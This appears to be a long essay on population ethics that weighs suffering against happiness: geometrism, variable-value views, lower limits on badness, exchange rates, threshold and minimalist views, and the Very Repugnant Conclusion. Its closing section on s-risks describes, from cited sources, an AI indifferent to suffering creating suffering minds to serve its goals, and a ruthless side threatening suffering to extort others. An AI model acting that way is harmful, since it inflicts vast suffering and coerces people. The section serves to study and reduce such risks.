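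Geometrism, which Sider (1991) set out in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, has an explicit rule for them. It sorts good lives from best to worst and, in a separate list, bad lives from worst to least bad. The first life in each list counts in full, and the theory divides each later one by a further factor of r, a number slightly above 1:

V = (u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …) + (v₁ + v₂/r + v₃/r² + …)

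Here the u's are the welfare levels of the good lives and the v's those of the bad ones. If r is 10/9, each weight is a tenth smaller than the last. Ten lives at −1 then total −6.5, the fiftieth adds only −0.006, and no number of them can total worse than

−1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10.

Sider thought the most plausible versions would put r close to 1. At r = 1.000000001, there is still a floor, but it is as low as the value of a billion such lives at full weight.

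Rank discounting limits how much the number of sufferers can matter, but not how much the severity of their suffering can. Suppose a world has so many lives at −1 that its total has practically reached −10. If one life at −10 is added, it is ranked first and gets full weight, and the total falls to −19. The total can never fall below ten times the value of the worst life, so adding a worse life lowers that limit.

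The ordering also makes geometrism count inequality as bad among lives below zero and good among lives above it. Two lives at −10 total −19, while lives at −15 and −5 total −19.5, which is worse even though the amount of suffering is the same. Two lives at 10 total 19, while lives at 19 and 0.5 total 19.45, which is better even though they contain less happiness. Sider did not endorse the theory, partly because of its extreme results about distribution.

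His other objection is that the view makes the value of creating two hermits, who would never meet anyone, depend on how life went in ancient Egypt. Suppose one hermit would have a life at 2 and the other a life at −1, and the only other people who ever live are fifty ancient Egyptians. If the Egyptians had lives at 3, the happy hermit comes fifty-first in the list of good lives and adds only 0.01, while the unhappy one subtracts 1, so creating the pair is bad. If the Egyptians had lives at −3, the happy hermit adds 2 and the unhappy one subtracts only 0.005, so creating the pair is good.

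Geometrism also leads to Another Absurd Conclusion, even though it limits both the total value of good lives and the total badness of bad ones. Suppose r is still 10/9, and one person in ten billion has a life at −2 while everyone else has a life at 1. One group of ten billion is worth 10 − 2 = 8, but ten groups are worth 10 − 13 = −3. The good lives reach their limit within the first group, while the bad lives are still far from theirs, so adding more groups makes the total negative, though never lower than −10.

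In variable-value views, the size of the population determines how much extra lives add. Thomas Hurka coined the term in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar view in 1989. According to Sider, Hurka drew support from endangered species, since people go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species because there are so few left. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, give the general form:

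V = average welfare × f(N)

N is the number of people who ever live, and f(N) increases with N, but more and more slowly. In one version, f(N) is N raised to a power between 0 and 1.

Spears and Stefánsson apply these views to good lives. For lives below zero, the formula, average welfare times f(N), goes wrong whether or not badness has a limit. If f(N) is the square root of N, 100 lives at −10 are worth −10 × 10 = −100. Adding 300 lives at −2 raises the average to −4 and the population to 400, so the value rises to −4 × 20 = −80, and the 300 additional lives of suffering count as an improvement.

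They also examine a rank-discounted view, which lists everyone from worst off to best off and multiplies the value of successive lives by β, β², β³ and so on, with β a little below 1. To set β, they assume that adding someone as well off as a professor in a rich country can't make the world worse. Adding the professor lowers the weight on everyone who is better off, so β has to be above 0.99999995, even if those people are barely better off. At that value of β, the total value of lives at −1 can't fall below about −20 million. A hundred million such lives would come within 1% of that floor, so ten billion would count as hardly any worse.

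The same exercise weakens the case for giving any less weight to each additional good life. If two trillion people will ever live, and are on average three times as well off as the professor, the power in the other version has to be at least about 0.67. But then it is better to have roughly 32 million people with a welfare of 0.1 than a thousand with a welfare of 100, which is an unwelcome result for people who adopted the view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the same curve applied to bad lives, then after two trillion lives at −1, one more would count for less than a ten-thousandth as much as the first.

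### Straight below zero

OscarD, the forum reader who objected to separate aggregation, suggested a fix in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary. Value would be average welfare times a concave function of population size, but the function would become linear when average welfare is below zero. The value of a world with net suffering is then its total welfare, so the 300 extra lives at −2 lower the value from −1,000 to −1,600, as they should.

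The table shows what each rule gives for a world that contains nothing but lives at −1.

| Rule | 1 life | 100 lives | 1,000,000 lives | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, or OscarD's proposal | −1 | −100 | −1,000,000 | None |
| Average × √N | −1 | −10 | −1,000 | None |
| Average × N/(1 + N/1,000) | −1 | −91 | −999 | −1,000 |
| Geometrism, r = 10/9 | −1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The square root sets no limit on how bad suffering can be, but it makes the millionth life of agony add only 0.0005 times as much badness as the first. This conflicts with Parfit's claim about suffering almost as much as a limit would.

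As OscarD intended, the proposal avoids scale tipping. If N is measured in star systems and f(N) = N/(1 + N), a utopia around a single star is worth 0.5 on its own. Adding it to a million galaxies of joy and a million of torment, about 10¹⁸ star systems in all, raises the average welfare to only 10⁻¹⁸, and the whole future is worth about that much.

But the scale still counts bads more heavily than goods. Adding one good star system to the balanced galaxies makes almost no difference. If they gain one star system of misery instead, the linear part applies and the future is worth −1, as far below extinction as the best future is above it.

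MacAskill replied that the proposal was the simplest variable-value view, Ng's, plus the linear part. He agreed that it avoids scale tipping, but raised three problems. It has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, since otherwise it is linear in practice. It violates separability, because what a life contributes depends on how many other people there are and how they fare. And it probably gives near-term extinction a very positive expected value, because the best futures can add only a little value while the worst can subtract without limit. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and gave them as part of the reason for favouring totalism, the view that only total welfare counts.

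### Weight and shape

Philosophers who ask whether bads matter more than goods are often asking about weight. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, for example, Woodard (2022) considers whether equal quantities of goods and bads contribute equally to how well a person's life goes, then asks a similar question about moral value. An exchange rate such as k = 5 gives bads more weight at every scale. OscarD's proposal instead gives goods and bads differently shaped curves, with the curve for goods bending and the one for bads staying straight.

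Suppose goods contribute G/(1 + G/100), which has a ceiling of 100, and each unit of bad subtracts 1. At very small quantities, one unit of good offsets one unit of bad, so the view seems to weigh them equally. The flourishing civilisation, with 100 units of good and 10 of suffering, is worth 50 − 10 = 40, and it would need about 4 more units of good to offset one more unit of suffering. If it grows tenfold, to 1,000 units of good and 100 of suffering, it is worth 91 − 100 = −9, and offsetting one more unit of suffering would take about 136 more units of good. Once there are more than 100 units of suffering, no amount of good can bring the total up to zero.

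No single value of k can describe this view, because the priority it gives to suffering depends on scale. Its holder would seem to give suffering no special priority when judging a village, but would seem an extreme pessimist when judging a galaxy. Forethought points out that as the ceiling on goods gets lower, such views approach strict negative utilitarianism, on which only the reduction of suffering counts.

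### Near the floor

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their Forethought essay that any meaningful lower limit on value seems implausible. They argue from choices in worlds that are already terrible, and the argument differs slightly between separate and joint aggregation.

Suppose a world contains 1,000 units of suffering and no goods. On the curve used earlier, it is worth −0.999, so no amount of further suffering can lower its value by as much as 0.001. Under separate aggregation, a little over a thousandth of a unit of good is enough to outweigh any such loss. An agent guided by this view should therefore be willing to create any amount of additional suffering for the sake of a brief pleasure elsewhere.

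Joint aggregation doesn't allow that trade, because the new torment would outweigh the pleasure in the total before the curve was applied. But it handles risk badly. Suppose the same world faces a coin toss in which heads brings enough good to compensate for the 1,000 units of suffering and tails brings a vast amount of further suffering. Heads is worth 0 and tails is worth slightly more than −1, so the gamble has an expected value of about −0.5, which is much better than the world's current −0.999. Even a chance of success of just over one in a thousand would be enough to favor the gamble, however much suffering failure brought.

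A defender of the floor might put it so low that no feasible world comes near it. These choices would then never arise, but the curve would be close to a straight line within the feasible range, so the floor would have almost no effect. The main reason for wanting a floor is to stop small chances of gigantic suffering from dominating every decision. It achieves this only if gigantic suffering falls on the flat part of the curve, where an extra million lives of agony make almost no difference.

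It is also hard to find a natural place for the flat part to begin. As Forethought notes, it seems one could make any dystopia twice as bad by making it bigger or the suffering in it more intense.

### Without a floor

Valuations that set no limit on badness run into a problem when outcomes are uncertain. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. The person accepts 50,000 swaps, ends up with a ticket that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of paying out, and dies that night.

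Beckstead and Thomas's argument also works for years of suffering. A year of agony for certain seems better than a 0.999 chance of ten years, which seems better than a 0.999² chance of a hundred. If every step is right and "better than" is transitive, a certain year of agony is better than a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. They call this negative recklessness. To avoid it while keeping transitivity, one has to accept negative timidity, the view that at some step the lower probability of suffering is no worse, however much the suffering is increased.

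Expected value theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Under this theory, choosing between negative recklessness and negative timidity is the same as choosing whether value has a lower limit, because timidity requires one and recklessness requires that there be none.

The effect is strongest if there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and each star system of misery is worth −1. A universe of 10²² miserable star systems is then worth −10²², and a one in 10²¹ chance of it lowers a plan's expected value by 10, which is ten times the value of getting the best future for certain. If goodness has no limit either, an equally tiny chance of vast happiness can balance the tiny chance of vast misery. This removes the bias towards pessimism, but decisions still depend on outcomes that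 will almost certainly never happen.

Ignoring very small probabilities, while leaving the badness of suffering unlimited, does not avoid the problem either. If an agent disregards every chance below one in 10¹⁵, she must treat any amount of torment at a probability just under that threshold as no worse than a modest amount just above it, which is again timidity. Beckstead and Thomas show that their dilemma applies to every theory of risky prospects that keeps transitivity, not only expected value theory.

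Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with some very plausible dominance principles and leads to an obsession with infinity, in which any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, beats every guaranteed finite one. Timid theories also have problems, including extreme risk aversion about goods and a dependence on events in remote regions of space and time. But Beckstead and Thomas think that, if anything, their arguments count most heavily against the negative form of timidity. They are especially sceptical of a lower limit because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

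This fits Parfit's judgment about the two hells, and it seems the stronger side. The case against a floor is that another million people could be in agony and the value would barely change. That is a comparison between outcomes, whereas the case for a floor rests on choices under extreme uncertainty, where people have poor intuitions about both options. A person could accept that the badness of suffering has no limit and still refuse to let one chance in 10²¹ determine what she does, but she would then sometimes have to choose the prospect her own theory ranks as worse.

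## How much good it takes to outweigh suffering

If the badness of suffering has no floor, plain subtraction, V = G − kB, is the simplest rule left, and the only number it leaves open is the exchange rate k. One way to see what a given k implies is to ask how much of a future can be bad before the whole is worse than nothing. If bads make up a share s of a future's contents and goods make up the rest, the average unit of contents is worth

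(1 − s) − ks = 1 − (1 + k)s

This is positive only if

s < 1/(1 + k)

The flourishing civilisation's share is 10/110, or one eleventh, which matches its break-even rate of k = 10. The table gives the break-even share for other rates, and the share at which a future stops being mostly great, assuming the best feasible future is the same size and contains no suffering. The last column applies the break-even share to a day with 16 waking hours, in which every moment holds either happiness or equally intense suffering.

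| Exchange rate (k) | Share of bads at break-even | Share at which the future stops being mostly great | Suffering in a break-even day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 8 hours |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 87 minutes |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 9.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 58 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million | one in two million | 0.06 seconds |

A large k is therefore enough for a suffering-focused view, without multiplying dimensions together. At k = 1,000, a civilisation whose experiences are 99.8% blissful is worse than nothing.

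A large k also applies equally to big and small futures, because only the proportion of good to bad matters. With 10²² star systems and a k of a million, almost 10¹⁶ systems could be full of misery before the whole became worse than nothing. Under separate aggregation with a low limit, one such system was enough to stop a full universe from being mostly great. With an exchange rate alone, k would have to be about 10²² for one miserable system to outweigh all the others.

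### From equal weight to no positive value

The idea that suffering has a special status has roots in Buddhist and Epicurean thought. Karl Popper started much of the modern debate in 1945, when he wrote that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help and that there is no similar appeal to make a contented person happier. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised modern versions of the idea in his 2013 essay "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian". Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, replied in *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering.

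Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, but they can still spend most of their effort on relieving suffering if that is usually the more efficient way to improve lives. Ord calls this position perfectly reasonable.

Others give suffering extra weight. Jamie Mayerfeld, whom Woodard quotes, imagines a drug with no drawbacks that produces joy as intense as the pain anaesthesia prevents. It seems clear to Mayerfeld that supplying this drug would matter less than supplying anaesthesia. On such a view, k is above 1, but enough happiness can still make up for any amount of suffering.

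On a threshold view, happiness can outweigh milder pains, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond some level of severity. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* defends a view of this kind. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, and happiness matters only when comparing outcomes with equal suffering, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

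Ajantaival (2024) goes further in a book on what he calls minimalist views, on which nothing has positive value in its own right. Some minimalists think wellbeing is the absence of pain or craving, others that it is the absence of frustrated preferences. Friendship, knowledge and joy can still be very valuable on these views, but only because they prevent or relieve problems. A life can likewise be worth living because of its effects on others, even though its own contents can never be worth more than zero.

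The table applies these positions to three cases. The first two compare a future with nothing, and the third compares two futures without suffering.

| Position | How to compare futures | 100 good, 10 of mild suffering | 100 good, 10 of extreme suffering | 200 good instead of 100, no suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | G − B | Better than nothing | Better than nothing | Better |
| Extra weight, k = 20 | G − 20B | Worse | Worse | Better |
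| Threshold | Least extreme suffering first, then G − B | Better | Worse | Better |
| Lexical | Least suffering first, then most good | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Minimalist | −B | Worse | Worse | Equally good |

These positions cannot be simply ranked by severity. A person with k = 20 is harsher than a threshold theorist on a civilisation whose only suffering is mild, but more lenient on a civilisation with one case of torture and unlimited joy. No finite k can reproduce a threshold, because enough happiness would always outweigh the suffering. Threshold and lexical views also violate the continuity axiom, so the gambles that define Forethought's scale cannot be used to assign them a number.

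On minimalist views, the contents of a future are worth at most 0, so the scale from 0 to 1 has almost no use. A future can then be better than extinction only if its inhabitants prevent suffering that would otherwise have happened elsewhere.

### What the exchange rate measures

Ord argues that giving suffering extra weight may not be coherent. Saying that a unit of suffering matters more than a unit of happiness requires a common scale, and he finds only two candidates. If the units measure moral value, a unit of each is equally important by definition. If they measure how much an experience raises or lowers a person's wellbeing, a different problem arises, which he considers the main argument against negative utilitarianism.

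Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness, where both are units of wellbeing. The trade leaves each of them 5 units better off. But if suffering counts three times as much as happiness (k = 3), the trade's moral value is 10 − 15 = −5. On this view the trade is bad, even though it benefits everyone. Ord thinks ordinary life is full of such trades, such as when people exercise or run for a bus so as not to miss the start of a play.

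Vinding replies that Ord has overlooked a third candidate, felt intensity. If pleasures and pains can be equally intense, someone can coherently hold that a pain harms a person more than an equally intense pleasure benefits her. The extra weight is then part of the measure of wellbeing, and the view no longer rules out trades that make people better off. He adds that classical utilitarians need a common scale just as much, since calling pleasure and pain "equally important" also means comparing two quantities.

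He also questions the examples. Exercise prevents illness and arriving on time avoids embarrassment, so people may accept some suffering in these cases to avoid more of it. People also make choices that harm them, such as smoking. And one can reverse Ord's case by imagining people who all refuse a period of agony, even though the bliss offered in return would more than compensate them by a classical utilitarian's calculation.

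The reply about intensity refutes the charge of incoherence and considerably narrows the other objection. Ord's argument still applies to someone who first works out how good each life is for the person living it, counting all her pains and pleasures, and then gives the pains an extra moral penalty. That person could respond by applying the penalty only to trade-offs between people, so that it never overrides a trade-off within one life.

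Measuring intensity is a separate problem. Woodard asks us to compare two pairs of outcomes. In one, a man called Smith is at either −10 or −1, and in the other he is at either 1 or 10. The first difference can matter more only if the numbers stand for quantities of pain and pleasure. If they stand for value, the differences are equal by definition.

Some psychologists think people can match intensities across different senses, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste. If people can also match the intensity of a pleasure to that of a pain, multiplying intensity by duration would show when the quantities of each are equal, at least for one person. Woodard tried to weigh half an hour in a warm bath against half an hour of equally intense cold, and could not confidently say whether adding both would make his life better or worse. He suspected that he was judging the quantities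 by their value, when the comparison requires measuring them independently of it.

Two people can disagree about k and still agree about every trade between the worst pain and the greatest pleasure. Suppose one thinks the worst pain is 100 times as intense as the greatest pleasure and sets k at 1, while the other thinks they are equally intense and sets k at 100. They will make the same trades, so we couldn't tell from those choices which of them gives suffering more weight.

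### Rose thorns and a chain of pains

Ord uses thought experiments to object to the stronger views. In one, a thriving utopia without any suffering is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with only muzak and potatoes. Someone who gives happiness no value would be indifferent to this loss, which Ord calls devastatingly callous. In another, an inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds the pain well worth it for the scent of the rose. On the lexical view, we would be obliged to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes if that prevented the prick.

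Vinding thinks the case is persuasive largely because of its framing. Words such as "threat" and "lose" suggest that somebody will mind, but the case requires that nobody in the poorer world feels any boredom or regret. He proposes starting from an empty world and choosing which of the two to create. Creating the untroubled people is then less obviously a mistake, and in the second case only the happier world contains any suffering, however brief. On views that count frustrated preferences as bads, taking happiness away from people who want to keep it would also be worse than never creating them.

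Starting from an empty world removes a bias in favour of what already exists, but part of the objection remains. Many people would still prefer to create the joyful world, even with the thorn in it. People who don't share that preference will find minimalism attractive, and Ord's example gives them no further reason to change their minds.

His objection to thresholds is more technical. He imagines a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with barely detectable differences between neighbours. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinprick. With a hundred steps, each making the pain 1.5 times as bad, the agony is as bad as 4 × 10¹⁷ pinpricks. If some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, and more happiness always adds proportionate value, then enough happiness can outweigh the agony. Ord says a threshold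 theorist can avoid this conclusion only by accepting a strange jump in badness somewhere in the series.

Vinding objects that threshold theorists deny this argument's assumption that real numbers can represent the badness of every pain and that these numbers add up. A threshold theorist can hold that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely worse". The boundary also doesn't have to be sharp. In one version that Ajantaival describes, suffering goes from wholly bearable to wholly unbearable over a range, and only pains on opposite sides of the range differ in kind.

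But the chain argument doesn't need real numbers. Suppose that, at every step, for any group in pain, a large enough group in slightly milder pain is worse. By transitivity, some number of pinpricks is then worse than the agony. A threshold theorist has to say that this assumption is false at some step, or that at some steps it is neither clearly true nor clearly false. If the threshold is a gradual range, the theorist can give the second answer, which is less odd than a sudden jump. It still implies that, at some step, no number of people is definitely enough to make up for a tiny difference in pain.

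### One tortured life

A person who finds thresholds extreme may already hold beliefs that imply one. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold from five assumptions. He calls a life lousy if it is only just not worth living, and the other bad lives in his argument are full of torture. Three of the assumptions concern how populations rank:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
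- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Separability: adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.

The other two concern bad lives:

- Torture beats lousiness: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones.
- Bad lives can always outweigh: for any group of good lives, adding enough bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse, even if the bad lives are only lousy.

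The first step is to show that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, then so is a single tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as a thousand lousy ones. By separability, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as one tortured life plus a thousand lousy ones, which would be at least as good as two thousand lousy ones. If we keep replacing tortured lives in this way, we find that ten billion of them would be at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the premise that they are worse than any number of lousy ones. The same contradiction follows for any number in place of a thousand.

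If a trillion blissful lives were added to the world, adding some number of lousy lives with them would make the addition bad overall. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so adding the blissful lives with one tortured life would be even worse. The argument works for any number of blissful lives, however good they are, so nothing can compensate for adding one tortured life to a population.

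Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. His paper is mostly about what it costs to escape it.

| Who escapes | Assumption rejected | What they accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarians | Torture beats lousiness | Enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of pure agony |
| Average and variable-value theorists | Separability | The value of a new life can depend on how the ancient Egyptians fared |
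| Critics of transitivity | Transitivity | "At least as good as" can fail to carry over from one comparison to the next |
| Believers in incomparable populations | Completeness | A threshold of many tortured lives instead of one |
| Lexical total utilitarians | Bad lives can always outweigh | One excellent life can make up for any number of lousy ones |

Anyone who gives each life a finite score and adds up the scores has to agree with the total utilitarian that enough lousy lives are as bad as one tortured life, even if k is enormous. If a tortured life contains 1,000 units of suffering and a lousy one contains a net 0.1, then 10,000 lousy lives are as bad as the tortured one. Raising k makes both kinds of life worse in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. Philosophers call this result the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, though some of them don't find it repugnant.

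Giving up completeness helps much less than it seems to. The second half of the argument works without completeness and shows that nothing can compensate for some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. By one estimate that Mogensen cites, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so ten billion would be one in 10¹⁸ of them.

Lexical total utilitarianism, in the last row of the table, gives each life two scores, one for deep and important things, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for trivial goods and bads. It adds up each kind separately and compares the totals for important things first. If an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a lousy one (0, −1), an excellent life together with a trillion lousy ones totals (1, −1,000,000,000,000). This is better than an empty world at (0, 0) because its first score is higher. A tortured life might score (−1, 0), and two excellent lives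 would then outweigh it.

Mogensen points out that whether today's world is good on balance could depend on this choice. About 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish are alive at any time, and most wild animals die very young. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007 and slaughtered them at four to eight weeks old. In one study, about 28% of such birds had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter. Many of these lives may be slightly worse than nothing. If enough such lives can always outweigh good ones, there could easily be enough of them to make the world bad on balance, whereas a lexical total utilitarian can hold that the best human lives outweigh them all.

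This relies heavily on the judgment that a chicken's life is "only just" not worth living. If such a life were bad in even a small part of what is deep and important, billions of them would count in full against the human lives.

Thought experiments about a single victim may support a threshold, but only if they separate the badness of the victim's suffering from the wrong of exploiting her. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child by using her. If the child lived in a distant country and the city did nothing to cause her suffering, but people could rescue her only by destroying the city's happiness, he would no longer feel that they must. Mayerfeld, however, reports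 that his own intuition about a similar case survives this change.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Opponents of offsetting, the idea that enough good can make up for any bad, have a counterpart to the rose thorn. Compare a million people with wonderful lives, each containing 100 units of good, with a population made up of two groups. A million people in it have lives of agony, with 1,000 units of suffering each, and N others have lives barely worth living, with 0.01 units of good each. At k = 1, the second population is better if

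0.01N − 1,000,000,000 > 100,000,000

which holds once N exceeds 110 billion. This is the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It adds to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that the better population also contains any amount of agony one likes.

Giving suffering extra weight, k, only raises the N needed to outweigh it. N has to exceed about 10¹³ at k = 100 and about 10¹⁷ at k = 1,000,000. Since N can be as large as one likes, for any finite k some N is large enough to outweigh the suffering.

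The barely good lives could also be the "rollercoaster" lives Ajantaival describes, which contain unbearable agony and just enough bliss to come out slightly positive. At k = 1, a life with 1,000 units of suffering and 1,000.01 of bliss would be slightly positive, so everyone in the supposedly better population could go through agony. Replacing bliss with beauty, knowledge or justice gives a similar result, as long as enough of it can outweigh any suffering.

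In 2018 the economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson argued that this should not count against offsetting, because every plausible theory faces something just as bad. Their extended version does not depend on creating barely good lives. In this version, if a large enough existing population receives a tiny benefit per person, creating a million lives of agony along with those benefits is better than creating a million wonderful lives. In the example above, giving just over 110 billion people 0.01 units each would be enough. A theorist who assigns no value to adding barely good lives would still have to count these benefits.

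Budolfson and Spears attribute repugnance to adding up unlimited numbers of small amounts, which all plausible theories allow in some form. They conclude that repugnance isn't a reason to reject any theory if none can avoid it.

Ajantaival answers that minimalists avoid the original conclusion, since barely good lives have no positive value to add up. They do face a conclusion similar to the extended one. If additive minimalists could ease the pain of more than 100 billion people by 0.01 units each, they should accept a million new lives of agony to do so. Ajantaival grants this but finds it less repugnant, because the small benefits relieve people's pain. Minimalists would not create agony to please people who were already content, and they never count rollercoaster lives as good. Minimalists who add a threshold also reject this trade, because they hold that relieving any number of mild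 pains cannot justify one case of unbearable suffering.

The comparison depends heavily on which things count as repugnant. Ajantaival does not count the failure to create wonderful lives. In his view, people object to an empty world partly because they picture the friends, parents and citizens that its missing inhabitants would have been. He suggests imagining lives completely isolated from everyone else, whose absence nobody would ever notice, so that not creating them leaves no victim.

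This is a fair way to test the intuition, but some people will still have it afterwards. Someone who still thinks a billion isolated, joyful lives would be worth one pinprick will see their absence as a serious loss, and minimalism implies accepting that loss whenever creating joy carries any risk of pain. That person will think minimalism avoids one repugnant conclusion but leads to another.

Budolfson and Spears also claim more than their argument supports. Even if every theory has a repugnant implication, some may be much worse than others. For instance, it could matter how many good lives a theory requires before it accepts the lives of agony. A theorist with k = 1 accepts them for the sake of 110 billion barely good lives, close to common estimates of how many humans have ever been born, while one with k = 1,000,000 requires almost a million times as many.

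### When no exact rate exists

So far k has been a single number, although nobody seems able to say why it should be 20 and not 21. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that there is often no exact number. His example is a child who must eat five Brussels sprouts to get some jelly. For the child, this deal may be neither better nor worse than skipping both. It need not be exactly break-even either, because then taking away one sprout would make it clearly worthwhile, and the child may be just as torn over four.

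In the simplest version of his theory, a life has a quantity of happiness h and a quantity of suffering s. A pair of weights that sum to 1 turns them into a value:

V = w × h − (1 − w) × s

There is a range of correct values for w rather than just one, for example every value from 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to exchange rates from about 0.67 to 1.5. One life is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high on every weight in the range. If the order of two lives reverses between weights in the range, neither is at least as good as the other.

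A life with 6 units of suffering is bad if it contains less than 4 units of happiness, because that is too little to outweigh the suffering even on the most optimistic weight. It is good if it contains more than 9. In between, it is neither better nor worse than a blank life, one with no happiness or suffering.

The same holds for whole futures. On this range of weights, a future is better than nothing if bads make up less than 40% of its contents, and worse if they make up more than 60%. A wider range of weights moves these thresholds further apart. If every k from 5 to 20 were acceptable, the flourishing civilisation would be worth anywhere from −100 to 50, so it would be neither better nor worse than nothing.

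A future in the middle of the range is neither better nor worse than nothing, but it isn't equal to nothing either. If the two were equal, adding one happy life would make the future better than nothing, whereas a future in the middle can gain a great deal and stay there. Adding happiness or removing suffering always makes a future better than it would otherwise have been, but these improvements may not settle whether that future should exist.

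Imprecise weights can therefore neutralise real gains. Suppose people can add 10 units of pure happiness to the world, but only by also adding a distant society with 1,000 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. The package is worth −196 on the most pessimistic weight and 206 on the most optimistic, so it is neither good nor bad, although the 10 units alone would be good. Thornley thinks some of this is correct. He stresses that, on his view, only lives with some suffering can neutralise a good, so blank lives never do.

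Thornley also admits that his view doesn't avoid every repugnant result. Lives with a tiny pleasure and no pain are good on every weight, so enough of them are better than any population of wonderful lives and would outweigh any amount of agony. But his view avoids the repugnant result involving rollercoaster lives, in which agony and bliss almost balance, because such lives are bad on the pessimistic weights. With the weights above, a life with 1,000 units of suffering needs more than 1,500 of happiness before adding it clearly improves the world.

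An imprecise k seems closer to what people believe than a precise one. It also lets someone be suffering-focused without false precision. They can hold that k is at least 10, have no view about its upper limit, and still conclude that any future with more than 9.1% bads is not better than nothing.

### What people judge

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what most people would say, so psychologists have begun to survey people. Vinding cites "Population ethical intuitions", a 2022 paper by Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin, among the evidence that the public favours some asymmetry between happiness and suffering. Participants thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall.

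Answers of this kind translate into exchange rates. If a person says that a share p of a population must be happy for it to break even, and the happy and unhappy people feel equally strongly, then

k = p/(1 − p)

An answer of 60% implies a k of 1.5, 75% implies 3 and 99% implies 99. Near the top of the scale, small changes in the answer change k a lot. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises k from 99 to 999, and few respondents can have a considered view about which of the two they mean.

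The wording could matter even more. In Rozin and Royzman's button exercise, students wanted at least 800 minutes of pleasure for one minute of pain. Taken literally, their answers imply a k of 800 or more, at which a future with 0.13% suffering would be worse than nothing. Woodard recommends leaving actions out of such questions, because a reluctance to harm can be mistaken for a judgment about value. Asking which of two existing populations is better comes closer to measuring k.

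It still leaves the problem of intensity. Researchers can tell respondents that the suffering and happiness are equally strong, but respondents may imagine torture on one side and a pleasant holiday on the other. A k of 3 could then mean that they give suffering three times the weight, or that they weight the two equally but picture the suffering as three times as intense. To tell these apart, researchers would need respondents to match the two experiences in intensity before valuing them, which is the task Woodard found so hard.

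Averages can also be misleading. If half of a sample would accept equal numbers of happy and unhappy people, and the other half thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture, there is no meaningful average k. Any figure the researchers reported would depend on how they coded the second group. Surveys about mild unhappiness would also miss the disagreement, since a threshold theorist may weigh mild suffering and happiness equally.

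Surveys can show when philosophers are wrong to claim that everyone shares their intuitions, and which judgments change with the wording, but they can't show that the popular exchange rate between good and suffering is the right one. Vinding makes this point in response to Ord's examples from daily life, arguing that the popularity of a trade-off is weak evidence that it is justified. The same caution applies to the surveys he cites in support of asymmetry.

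## Large-scale suffering in futures shaped by AI

Even someone who has decided how to weigh suffering against good things needs some idea of how much suffering a future will contain to judge it. A civilisation with advanced AI is especially hard to assess, because most of its suffering could happen where its citizens never look, in data centres or on distant planets.

Much of the thinking about how AI could lead to large-scale suffering comes from a small literature on s-risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor described several routes in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). An AI indifferent to suffering might create suffering minds, as workers or inside simulations, for even a slight benefit to its goals. In a conflict, a ruthless side might threaten to cause suffering in order to extort a compassionate one. Sotala and Gloor examined these routes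 in more detail in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) and also discussed human cruelty.

Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) focuses on s-risks that are realistic and avoidable, according to *New book on s-risks*, the post announcing it. Baumann sorts s-risks into incidental ones (side effects of pursuing another goal), agential ones (harm that someone intends) and natural ones (suffering that arises without anyone's involvement). DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same types.

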